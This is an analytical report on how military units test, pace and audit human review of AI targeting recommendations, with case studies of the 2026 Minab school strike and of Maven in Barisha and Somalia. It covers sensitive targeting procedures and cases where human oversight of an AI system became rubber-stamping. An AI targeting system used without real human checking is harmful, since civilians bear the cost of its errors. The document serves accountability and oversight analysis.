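Professional status isn't reliable protection either. Before their training, the intelligence analysts were right about 72% of the images, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which those images came. The two sets of images weren't identical, but there is no sign that the analysts' profession helped them with this task. Analysts who work with satellite images every day may do much better on those.

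Cadets are only a partial substitute for officers. They have military training and expect to use these systems, but most have never spent a night shift confirming labels. Those at West Point took a survey that lasted a median of 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. Trials with cadets can show that a type of error is possible and worth testing for, but a unit has to test its own operators on its own system to estimate how often the error will happen.

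### Results that should stop a system

The unit should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, because afterwards there will always be some figure that has improved. Someone other than the supplier should set the limits, preferably the person who will have to answer for the intelligence. For a display with explanations, at least these results should stop it from going into use:

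1. Operators catch fewer of the machine's errors than they do with the plain display.
2. They catch fewer than the minimum the decision requires, even if explanations have improved the figure.
3. They reach the minimum only when they have more time than they will have in service.
4. They accept more of the worst errors, such as a hospital labelled as a military site, although the total has fallen.

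The display in the 200-output example fails the first of these. The unit could remove the explanations, but its operators would still accept 30 of 40 wrong outputs. It should not rely on their judgement as the main safeguard before a strike, with or without the explanations. It could still use the detector to decide where to send drones, because a second look will expose most mistakes there.

Commanders will object that a strict rule could keep a useful system out of a war. Sometimes they will be right, for example if the existing display is even worse or the unit has no other way to watch a road. The comparison with existing tools is meant to identify such cases. If operators catch 40% of errors with the old system and 60% with the new one, requiring at least 70% would leave them with the worse system. In that case, the unit might field the new system for a limited use and keep working on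 it.

An inconclusive result should not be treated as a pass. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" in errors caught may have included too few errors to show one. Even a perfect score on the worst cases leaves some uncertainty. If operators reject all 60 outputs that wrongly label a protected building as military, they could still accept as many as 5% of such outputs over the long run.

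## Judging machine reports during operations

Operators who pass such a test have shown that they can judge reports at the pace the testers set. In an operation, reports may come faster, the analyst may be ten hours into her shift, and a commander may be phoning for an answer. She needs a routine short enough to follow in those conditions, and her unit has to keep reports from arriving too fast for her to use it.

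### Four steps for one report

At 02:10 an analyst receives a report that reads "Command post, farmhouse, 84%". Before she passes it on for a possible strike, she can take four steps:

1. Check its age and source. The message is two minutes old, but the image behind it dates from 20:00 and the radio intercept from 21:30. A small headquarters can pack up and leave in an hour.
2. Find one piece of evidence that the system did not use. She phones the civil affairs officer, who keeps his own list of clinics, shelters and relief agencies. He tells her that an ambulance service moved to a farm in that area on Monday.
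3. Ask what would make the report wrong. Ambulances would also explain the radios and the parked vehicles. If this is their farm, a drone should be able to see stretchers or markings.
4. Accept, hold or reject the report, and record why. She holds it, asks for a drone to look at 05:30, and writes, "Radios and vehicles also fit an ambulance station. Civil affairs is checking which farm."

Including the telephone call, this takes about five minutes. If she only had to decide where to send a drone, the first step and a quick look at the image would be enough.

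Checking a machine's report can be very simple. In her interview with Hendrix, Katrina Manson describes American troops in Afghanistan in 2001 who called in a strike with a device whose battery had run out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own location, and the missile hit the Americans. An operator could have caught the error in seconds by comparing the coordinates with his own position on a map, without knowing anything about the software.

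Analysts will be most tempted to skip the third step when a report matches what they already expect. Anna Rosalie Greipl gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A system meant to detect threats from how people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. If the soldier reading the alert already suspects the man, the mistake will probably go unnoticed. Asking what else could explain the walk at least gives the soldier something to look for, such as a crutch.

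A report held for further checking needs a person to follow it up and a deadline for ending the hold. Otherwise held reports accumulate until somebody clears the list by accepting them all. For example, if a drone was due to check a farmhouse and hasn't flown by the deadline, the farmhouse should come off the list of possible targets, though it can stay on the map as a place to watch.

An analyst's written reason for a judgment about a machine report should mention the evidence, because "reviewed and confirmed" would fit any report. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers should be recorded in a form that an independent reviewer could use. One sentence from the analyst about the specific evidence would be a good start on such a record.

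### Petrov's evidence from outside the system

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in Kovite's example, judged the 1983 missile warning in much this way. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Petrov couldn't have known that, and he had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

The small number of missiles was the best of the reasons he later gave, because it relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin rather than on any sensor. The absence of radar detections was weaker evidence at first, since the ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, but it became stronger with every minute that passed. An analyst checking the farmhouse should similarly ask whether a second source could have detected anything yet before she treats the lack of a report from it as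 evidence against the first.

Petrov later put his chances of being right at about 50-50. One correct guess doesn't show how often other officers would have been right, and if the attack had been real, his decision would have delayed the Soviet response. But he did act on his doubts, even though the system rated its warning as highly reliable.

After the 1983 Soviet false missile alarm, Stanislav Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the logbook. He answered that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. A unit that wants reasons on record should therefore let people dictate them, or let them choose a code for the reason at the time and add a sentence of explanation within the hour.

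### Seventy-two seconds

Petrov had one alarm to judge, whereas US Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, according to Probasco. Probasco also reports that in exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

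If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get:

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

Combining these figures is only an illustration. The staff figure comes from exercises, the hourly figure is an ambition for many firing units, and nobody has reported that 20 people did this. The calculation also overstates the time available, because it assumes that all 20 people only review, never take a break and never look at the same report twice. If two people have to see each report, each has 36 seconds for it, and a commander who has to approve all 1,000 herself has 3.6 seconds for each.

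At five minutes a report, 20 reviewers can check 240 an hour. Reviewing all 1,000 reports each hour would take 84 people at a time, or 168 in two twelve-hour shifts. That is far more than a cell of 20 but less than a tenth of the staff of the 2003 cell, so an army could give every report five minutes and still keep most of the saving in staff.

Manson's figures for Maven's actual capacity are lower than the army's ambition. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she puts it at around 1,000 targets a day before the system included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. This fits a claim in her book, quoted by CSIS, from an unnamed NGA official who credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both accounts may come from the same official, so they shouldn't count as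 separate confirmations.

With 20 reviewers in two shifts, 1,000 targets a day would leave more than 14 minutes for each target, and 5,000 would leave just under three. The language models might do some of the reading, but the reviewers would then also have to check it.

Processing a target is also different from striking it. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system. Manson, more cautiously, told Hendrix that the total was not necessarily due to AI. By early April the forces had struck about 12,000 targets, or roughly 300 a day since the war began. If those figures are about right, Maven could process some 17 times as many targets as the forces were striking. A longer list may help a commander choose better targets, but beyond a certain point it mostly adds work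 for the people who check it.

### Clicking "accept"

GZERO Media also relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic. He came round to the system and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, retold by a reporter, and it includes no figure for how many of the targets were wrong. But his change of mind means a unit can't assume that sceptical recruits will stay sceptical.

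Maven's developers told Manson that humans were involved at six points in the decision cycle. With the system's help, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at a fourth the person had become a supervisor. At the time of her reporting, in 2023 and 2024, people still made the final decision to strike, but fewer colleagues had examined the target beforehand. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person placed only at the end of such a process may provide only the appearance of control.

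Congress heard similar warnings on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they told the commission human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance spoke about the approval button, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty about time pressure, and the ethicist Joe Chapa about auditing and training.

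The commission is a human rights forum in the House of Representatives and doesn't write defence law. No Pentagon official was on the witness list, so none could be questioned there about how much time reviewers actually get. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that they were concerned the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

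Manson has asked the military to disclose how long it takes to make each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Those figures would settle much of this argument. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the artillery targeter was unusual.

### When waiting costs lives

An analyst has the most reason to act quickly on a machine's report when a launcher may be about to fire, because an analyst who delays will be partly responsible for whatever it hits. Whether to take five minutes to check the report first depends on how often such reports are right.

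Suppose a five-minute check catches half of the wrong reports, and a real launcher has a one-in-four chance of firing while the analyst checks. If 80% of reports near the front are right, checking 100 of them would prevent 10 wrong strikes but let 20 launchers fire, so the delay is hard to defend there. It is easy to defend in the rear district, where only about 15% of reports are right, because checking 100 of them would prevent about 42 wrong strikes and let about four launchers fire.

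When the target is a fixed building, waiting five minutes usually has no drawback except the staff time it takes. Even when calculations favor attacking immediately, they can't make the attack lawful, because a report with a 15% chance of being right is too unreliable for anyone to conclude from it that the target is military.

Slow human review also missed things. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day before Maven and still missed a lot. During a live operation in Somalia, an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

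At first, those algorithms performed so badly that the analysts stopped using them. The software assessed each frame of video separately, which made its marks flicker, and it picked out far too many objects. The developers also had to choose between marking a person with a box and with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. The algorithms became useful only after someone who understood the analysts' work sat with them and adjusted how they used the software.

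Software can also do the routine parts of the four steps. It can check every proposed target against a list of hospitals and block any record that nobody has confirmed in the past year. People tend to forget such checks late at night, and automating them gives the analyst more time for the telephone call.

The effect of image-analysis software depends on how a unit uses the time it saves. If software halves the work of examining an image, an analyst can examine twice as many images or spend twice as long on the doubtful ones. According to the Pentagon, Drew Cukor hoped when Project Maven began that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. By that measure, only examining more images would count as progress.

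### What a commander can change

A commander with 20 reviewers and 1,000 reports an hour could protect the reviewers' judgement in several ways, but each has a drawback.

| Option | Effect on the 20 reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the volume | 240 reports an hour at five minutes each | 760 reports an hour go unread |
| Grade review by stakes | 100 possible strikes get 7.5 minutes each, and 900 minor reports get 30 seconds | A serious report graded as minor gets 30 seconds |
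| Add a second reviewer who can't see the machine's answer | Five people spend three minutes on each of the 100 possible strikes | First reviews fall from 72 to 54 seconds |
| Plant test errors | Reviewers get 20 false reports an hour, and their times show who is looking | Staff have to make the errors and keep them out of the real target list |
| Protect time | Each reviewer leaves the queue for ten minutes an hour | Reviews fall to 60 seconds |
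| Give reviewers authority to halt | Nothing changes until somebody uses it | A 20-minute halt leaves about 333 reports waiting |

Only the cap and the grading give reviewers more time for serious reports. The commander should start with one of these, because a second reviewer or a rest break lengthens the queue if the number of reports stays the same.

A cap requires someone to decide which 240 reports people read. If the software chooses the ones with the highest scores, reviewers will mostly see reports it rates as most certain. A better rule would put immediate threats to people first and add a small random sample of the rest. The limit should also follow the number of staff on duty. If five of the 20 fall ill, the limit should drop to 180.

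Matching the depth of each review to the stakes is probably the best use of analysts' time. But an analyst may give a machine's report of a farmhouse only a light check because it is needed for a map, and a planner may later select that farmhouse for a strike. The software should record the purpose of each review and return the report for a full review when its use changes.

The second reviewer has to judge the image before she sees the label or her colleague's answer. Suppose the first reviewer catches 25% of the machine's errors and the second, working without the label, catches 60%. Together they catch 70% if their mistakes are independent, and fewer if the same blurred image misleads both. The second reviewer will also reject some correct reports, and a third person has to settle those cases. Finding these people may be the hardest part. Bode notes that Britain and Japan, among others,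 struggle to recruit and keep personnel and see AI as a possible way to make up for the shortage.

Planted errors test reviewers much as airport X-ray machines test screeners by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to a harmless bag. Each reviewer would get about 12 in a twelve-hour shift. If she catches six, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 21% to 79%, so it would be unfair to discipline her for that result. The 240 planted errors across the whole team give a much more precise estimate of the team's rate, accurate to about six percentage points. The software must reveal and delete each false report as soon as the reviewer answers, or a false target could be sent to a gun crew.

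Besides the breaks, a commander can set a minimum time for some decisions, such as five minutes before anyone may approve a strike on a fixed building. Reviewers may not use that time to examine the output. Greipl thinks that minimum times and other rules that force people to engage with the output may reduce the risk but are unlikely to be enough. The minimum does at least protect an analyst from an impatient superior, because she can't answer sooner.

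An analyst who sees three clinics labelled as barracks in an hour should be able to stop that model from proposing strikes, while drones keep using it to decide where to look. Giving her this authority on paper is easy, but she will hesitate to use it if she expects to be blamed for the delay. Marijan says reviewers need authority and institutional support as well as training and time. The commander's response when someone stops the system over a false alarm will show whether reviewers have that support.

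### Training and the loss of skill

Most training shows people how to operate a system when it works. Manson argues that operators also have to know where it fails, and that forces too often discover the worst failures in the field. Exercises for reviewers should therefore include the system's usual mistakes, presented at the pace of a real shift. Reviewers should also practise saying "hold" to a colonel who wants an answer, which is difficult and which lessons on neural networks won't prepare them to do.

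Most analysts who can challenge a label today learned to read images before software labelled them. Their successors may never have done the work without help. A new analyst who has confirmed 50,000 boxes that software drew around possible targets may have had very little practice at finding a launcher in an unmarked picture. The unit may not notice this lack of practice until the network fails, or until the enemy changes its camouflage and the model stops finding anything.

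One remedy for declining skill is to have each analyst work without the machine for half a day a week, about 10% of her working time, on images whose contents somebody has since checked. The unit can use the scores to see whether analysts are getting worse, provided it keeps the difficulty roughly constant. The commander can also use them to estimate realistically how many reports her staff could handle if she halted the system.

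A draft defence act in the US Senate includes a bill by Senators Kelly and Cotton that would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects the retention of essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft may not pass Congress. The assessment would be more useful if the Pentagon measured people's skills before they came to depend on the software, because it could not reconstruct that baseline later.

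### Signs that review has become a formality

Near-total acceptance of a machine's reports is the clearest warning sign that an analyst is not checking them properly, but the acceptance rate means little without the machine's error rate. Suppose tests show that 10% of a model's reports are wrong, and an analyst rejects or holds one report in 200. She is catching at most 5% of the errors. If only 0.5% of the reports are wrong, she could be catching every error.

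Decision times can also indicate whether a reviewer is examining the images. A careful reviewer needs longer for a smudge under trees than for a tank in an open field, so one who spends six or seven seconds on each probably isn't examining either. Very short times are suspicious too, because nobody can have studied an image that takes four seconds to load if they approved it after three.

Comparing acceptance rates at different queue lengths can be even more revealing. Suppose a team accepts 88% of reports when ten are waiting and 99% when a hundred are waiting. Unless the images are easier in busy periods, the length of the queue is affecting the team's decisions. Other signs of cursory review are written reasons that repeat the same phrase, a week with no held reports, and planted errors that the team accepts as often as correct reports.

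Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection may drift downward as states accept less human judgement. A unit can miss a similar slow decline in its own checking if it compares each month only with the one before. If a team catches 60% of planted errors in January and loses two points every month, no single drop looks alarming, but by December it catches 38%. The commander should compare each month with a minimum she set before the operation began.

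Reprimanding analysts for quick decisions achieves little, because they can leave images open for longer. When the signs appear, the commander would do better to cut the number of reports first and see whether analysts start marking the planted errors "reject".

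## Finding out who answers when the intelligence was wrong

Even a team that catches most planted errors will miss some real ones, and sooner or later one will lead to an attack on the wrong people. Investigators then have to establish what each person knew at the time and what they could have done about it. They can do this only if somebody kept the evidence, so a headquarters has to decide what to record before it knows which decisions investigators will examine.

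### What an inquiry will need

Suppose a commander bombs a clinic that her map showed as a barracks. Within hours, somebody rightly corrects the database. If the correction overwrites the old entry, investigators a month later will find a building labelled "clinic" and nothing to explain why anyone attacked it. The database therefore has to keep every earlier version of an entry, with the time of each change and the name of whoever made it.

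The unit also needs to keep the exact version of the software, its settings and the data it received, because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks about it. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the unit has to save the text that the officer read, since rerunning the model won't reliably reproduce it.

Investigators also need to see the screen as she saw it. A log may prove that the system held the date of the barracks record without proving that her display showed it. A saved image of the screen would show whether it did. These images need little storage. At one megabyte each, images of 1,000 reports an hour would take up 24 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory stick.

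Recording what was available but not shown is harder, because nobody can list everything an officer didn't see. Software can at least log which sources it searched, which it couldn't reach and which results or warnings it left off the display. The log won't cover systems that aren't connected to the platform, so their owners have to keep dated copies so that investigators can search each system, as it stood that night, for the building's coordinates.

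Each time someone accepts intelligence or dismisses a warning, the record needs their name, the time, the purpose and the reason. The time shows whether a correction arrived before or after the decision. Reasons collected weeks later are much weaker evidence. Several of the crew on the Vincennes, for example, remembered an altitude that the ship's tapes contradicted.

The unit should keep the logs for an entry for as long as anyone can still use it for targeting, because the decisive mistake may be many years old. Somebody outside the command should also hold a copy, since a command under investigation has an interest in controlling the evidence. But a full log of what a force knows and doubts would be valuable to an enemy, so access has to be limited.

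Investigators are prone to hindsight even when they have a perfect log. Anyone who knows that a building was a school will spot the football pitch in the image at once. To judge the original analyst fairly, investigators could mix the image with fifty others and show the set to analysts who don't know about the strike. If nine in ten notice the pitch, missing it looks careless. If only two in ten do, the fault lies mainly with a procedure that depended on someone noticing it.

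### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Staff had just heard that the war had begun and were telephoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit the steps. She said a second followed less than a minute later. Other witnesses and officials reported three missiles.

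Missiles also hit the naval compound next door, which belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks at least eight impact points across the compound and the school.

Casualty counts differ. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and withdrew an earlier total of 168. Some American reports still cite Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The figure for children may come from misreading the old total. Airwars' count is the easiest to check because it lists the names.

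The school stood on land that had once belonged to the IRGC base. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 they showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance to the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted structures and a football field. Anyone with an internet connection could also have found the school online, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

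### What officials say the Pentagon inquiry found

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so nearly everything known about its findings comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, drawing on more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, the officials blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed targeting process, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

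In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times carried in June. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

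That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies". Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name protected sites. A planner who checked the school against the no-strike list would therefore have relied on the same database that listed it as a naval facility.

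The reports don't agree about the imagery. According to the New York Times, planners used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. But a picture from early 2019 should have shown it, since the fence was up by 2016 and the football field was there in 2018. The picture may have been older, as CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets dated back more than ten years. In that case, whoever maintained the record failed. Or the picture may have shown a school that nobody recognised, in which case whoever examined it failed. The saved image and the entry's history would quickly show which explanation is right.

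CNN also reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued alerts for staff to verify old records again, but commanders set them aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Analysts had updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last. That order makes sense for tracking positions, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, as with the clinic.

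The Pentagon had few people left whose main job was to look for civilians. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No specialist from that team reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review.

The site, still labelled as an IRGC facility, went through the Maven Smart System and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. The officials did not say how many did so, or whether any of them worked on the school target. The investigators may know, because they examined databases, imagery, communications and computer logs.

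### Palantir's answer

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was responsible for the strike. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users can come to expect more of a system than its formal role covers.

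Palantir's position on the data fits the public evidence. The wrong label was in a government database, and no account suggests that the company put it there. Its statement about identifying deficiencies describes what it had agreed to do, but does not settle whether it knew that users expected more. Developers who have spent years beside soldiers in exercises might well hear about such expectations. If the company heard about them and stayed silent, it would deserve some blame whatever its contract required, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

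After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence" for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A headquarters with these functions will find it harder to argue that such a check wasn't feasible, though their addition doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

The new check could also let more errors through if people stop looking for them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and people catch 20, leaving 30 errors. If people stop looking, 10 errors remain if the tool catches 40, but 35 remain if it catches only 15. Palantir's reported description includes no detection rate, so the Pentagon should measure it by testing the tool on old records whose errors are already known.

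### The UN mission and the American response

Independent experts on the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran separately reported in September that they had "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction needs. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack next door.

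The UN mission found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's view that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. If CNN is right that commanders overrode warnings, that would strongly support this view.

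The mission, however, says American forces chose the target because of inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old database entry. Both accounts could be true, for instance if planners believed the report about the commander because they already thought the building was a naval base. But a report about one man's whereabouts would be fairly recent and have its own source, so perhaps another group of people should explain themselves too.

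The mission's findings are not binding. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Neither statement, as quoted by Gulf News, addresses the evidence about the school. In March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles that struck the site. In July he accepted that old intelligence could possibly have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

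His own military had fewer doubts. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of its standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026).

### Who could have known and who could have stopped it

The analyst who left a written remark in 2019 knew the most. No report establishes whether this person could change the targeting database. If not, it would be harsh to blame the one person known to have noticed. The people who reviewed the building later had similar chances, and the inquiry should establish whether any of them could see the remark.

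The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for both MIDB and MARS, so it had the most power over the entry. It could also have known that many Iranian records were old. Its best defence is the amount of work needed to update them. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. If that means 3,000 targets, they managed at most 250 a month, and the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would have taken at least four months. But checking recent images for obvious signs of civilian life is much faster than a full update. At five minutes each, 1,000 images would take about 83 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for seven people.

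Officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates from DIA's outdated data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Middle East Eye. They could have looked at a recent commercial image or searched for the school's name, and could presumably have sent the target back. A joint-force commander can also order "target vetting", an optional review of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but the public still doesn't know whether anyone vetted this one or looked at a new image of it. Officers who thought that Maven had already checked for old data would have had less reason to check for it themselves.

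A civilian-harm specialist might have caught the mistake, but nobody had to consult one, and one person could hardly have reviewed 1,000 targets. Even the full team of ten might have missed it in such a long list. Hegseth is responsible for the shortage of specialists. Although he could not have known about this school, he could have foreseen that removing nine-tenths of the people who look for schools would make such a mistake more likely.

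If CNN's sources are right, the case against the senior commanders looks strongest, because they had the power to refuse the target and had been warned that intelligence on the list was old. Much depends on how specific the warning was, since an alert carried by most of the records would have revealed little about any one building. But a commander who approves the whole list despite such an alert still knowingly accepts that some of the labels will be wrong. The public doesn't know who gave the approval.

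The administration above them had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time for checking. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as haste in an emergency. Whoever chose the date could have delayed the assault or shortened the target list.

No explanation of Maven's models would have corrected the entry. A heat map would have highlighted a roof, and a faithful written reason would have been something like "IRGC facility, because the targeting database lists it as one". The officers needed to see the analyst's remark and when somebody last confirmed that label. A sentence in their training saying that Maven did not check whether intelligence was out of date would also have helped.

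### Maven in Barisha and Somalia

At Minab the error was in the data. A case from Syria raises the question of what happens when the model's detection is correct. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was aimed there. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day at an olive press.

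Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. Shabibi (2026) recounts the case in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, and relies on Katrina Manson's book for Maven's role. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after reporting by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results.

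The software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge who was in it, and an image of a moving van would have been poor evidence for that. The software was part of the cause of this attack, which it may not have been at Minab, because the commander might never have known about the vehicle without the detection. The decision to attack was still the commander's. Maven's role became public only in 2026, so for about seven years outsiders couldn't ask what the screen had shown.

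Shabibi writes mainly about Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Maven's models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi claims that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The Intercept published a version of the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

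A rise in civilian deaths after Maven arrived doesn't prove that Maven caused it, because other things changed around the same time. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Looser conditions could have raised civilian deaths with or without Maven, and they could also explain why the military chose to try Maven there.

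The number of strikes matters too. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes in a year and kills 10 civilians. The next year it has new software, carries out 50 strikes and kills 25. Civilian deaths have risen by 150%, though the average per strike is unchanged. But if the force could carry out the extra 30 strikes only because the software found targets faster, the software contributed to the extra deaths, however low the rate of harm per strike.

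To separate these effects, an analyst would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The number of strikes its algorithms assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and outsiders would need the same information for Somalia. They would also need to know about attacks that commanders decided against because of reassuring information from Maven.

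Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence of reduced harm is therefore much easier to defend than any claim about cause. It is also useful, because supporters of Maven have argued that AI makes targeting more accurate. They have the same problem with evidence as their critics, except that the Pentagon could solve it by releasing the records.

### Remedies

Discipline makes sense when somebody saw a warning, had the power to act on it and chose not to. It works badly when the blame is spread over seven years and several offices. The people named in the logs would be the easiest to punish, including the analyst who wrote the remark, while colleagues who wrote nothing would be safe. Discipline can also discourage honesty. Analysts deciding whether to report bad news about Minab will remember that General Jeffrey Kruse, the DIA's director, lost his job after a 2025 agency assessment contradicted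 the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

Institutional liability, which holds the state as a whole responsible, suits an accumulation of small failures better. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Families can be paid long before anyone settles which officer was most at fault. But the money may come from a budget that has nothing to do with databases or targeting staff, so the offices that made the mistakes may face no pressure to change.

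Contracts can bind the supplier, over whom a commander has little authority. A contract could require Palantir to show the age of every label and to hand over logs after a strike. It should also list the checks that the software doesn't perform and require the company to repeat that list in training. Making the company liable for the accuracy of government data would be unwise, because it can't verify that data, but it could fairly be liable if a promised check for old records failed to run.

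A published inquiry helps with all of these, because outsiders can see whether the remedy fits the failure. The independent investigator submitted a report in April, yet by mid-October the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. Senior officials intend to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could delay that by not declaring the report complete, so a deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

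Secrecy also kept lessons from commanders who were still launching strikes. Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" the interviews, which could have helped those commanders avoid similar mistakes. By early July, DIA had not begun the third stage of damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the investigators had to be separate from any agency involved in the strike. The concern is reasonable, since DIA would have been reviewing a failure of its own database. Another source said that both reviews could have gone ahead. Air forces often hold two inquiries after a crash, a confidential one to prevent another crash and a separate one to establish fault, and the same arrangement would have worked here.

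Correcting the databases is the fastest way to protect people, and it doesn't require proving anyone's guilt. Changing the entry for one destroyed school achieves very little, so staff should search the unconnected tools for every remark about a change of use and compare its coordinates with the target list. A named person should resolve each match by a set date, and the system should keep the site off every strike list until they do. A new image will be enough to check some records, but others may require calling the analyst who wrote the remark, who may no longer work there.
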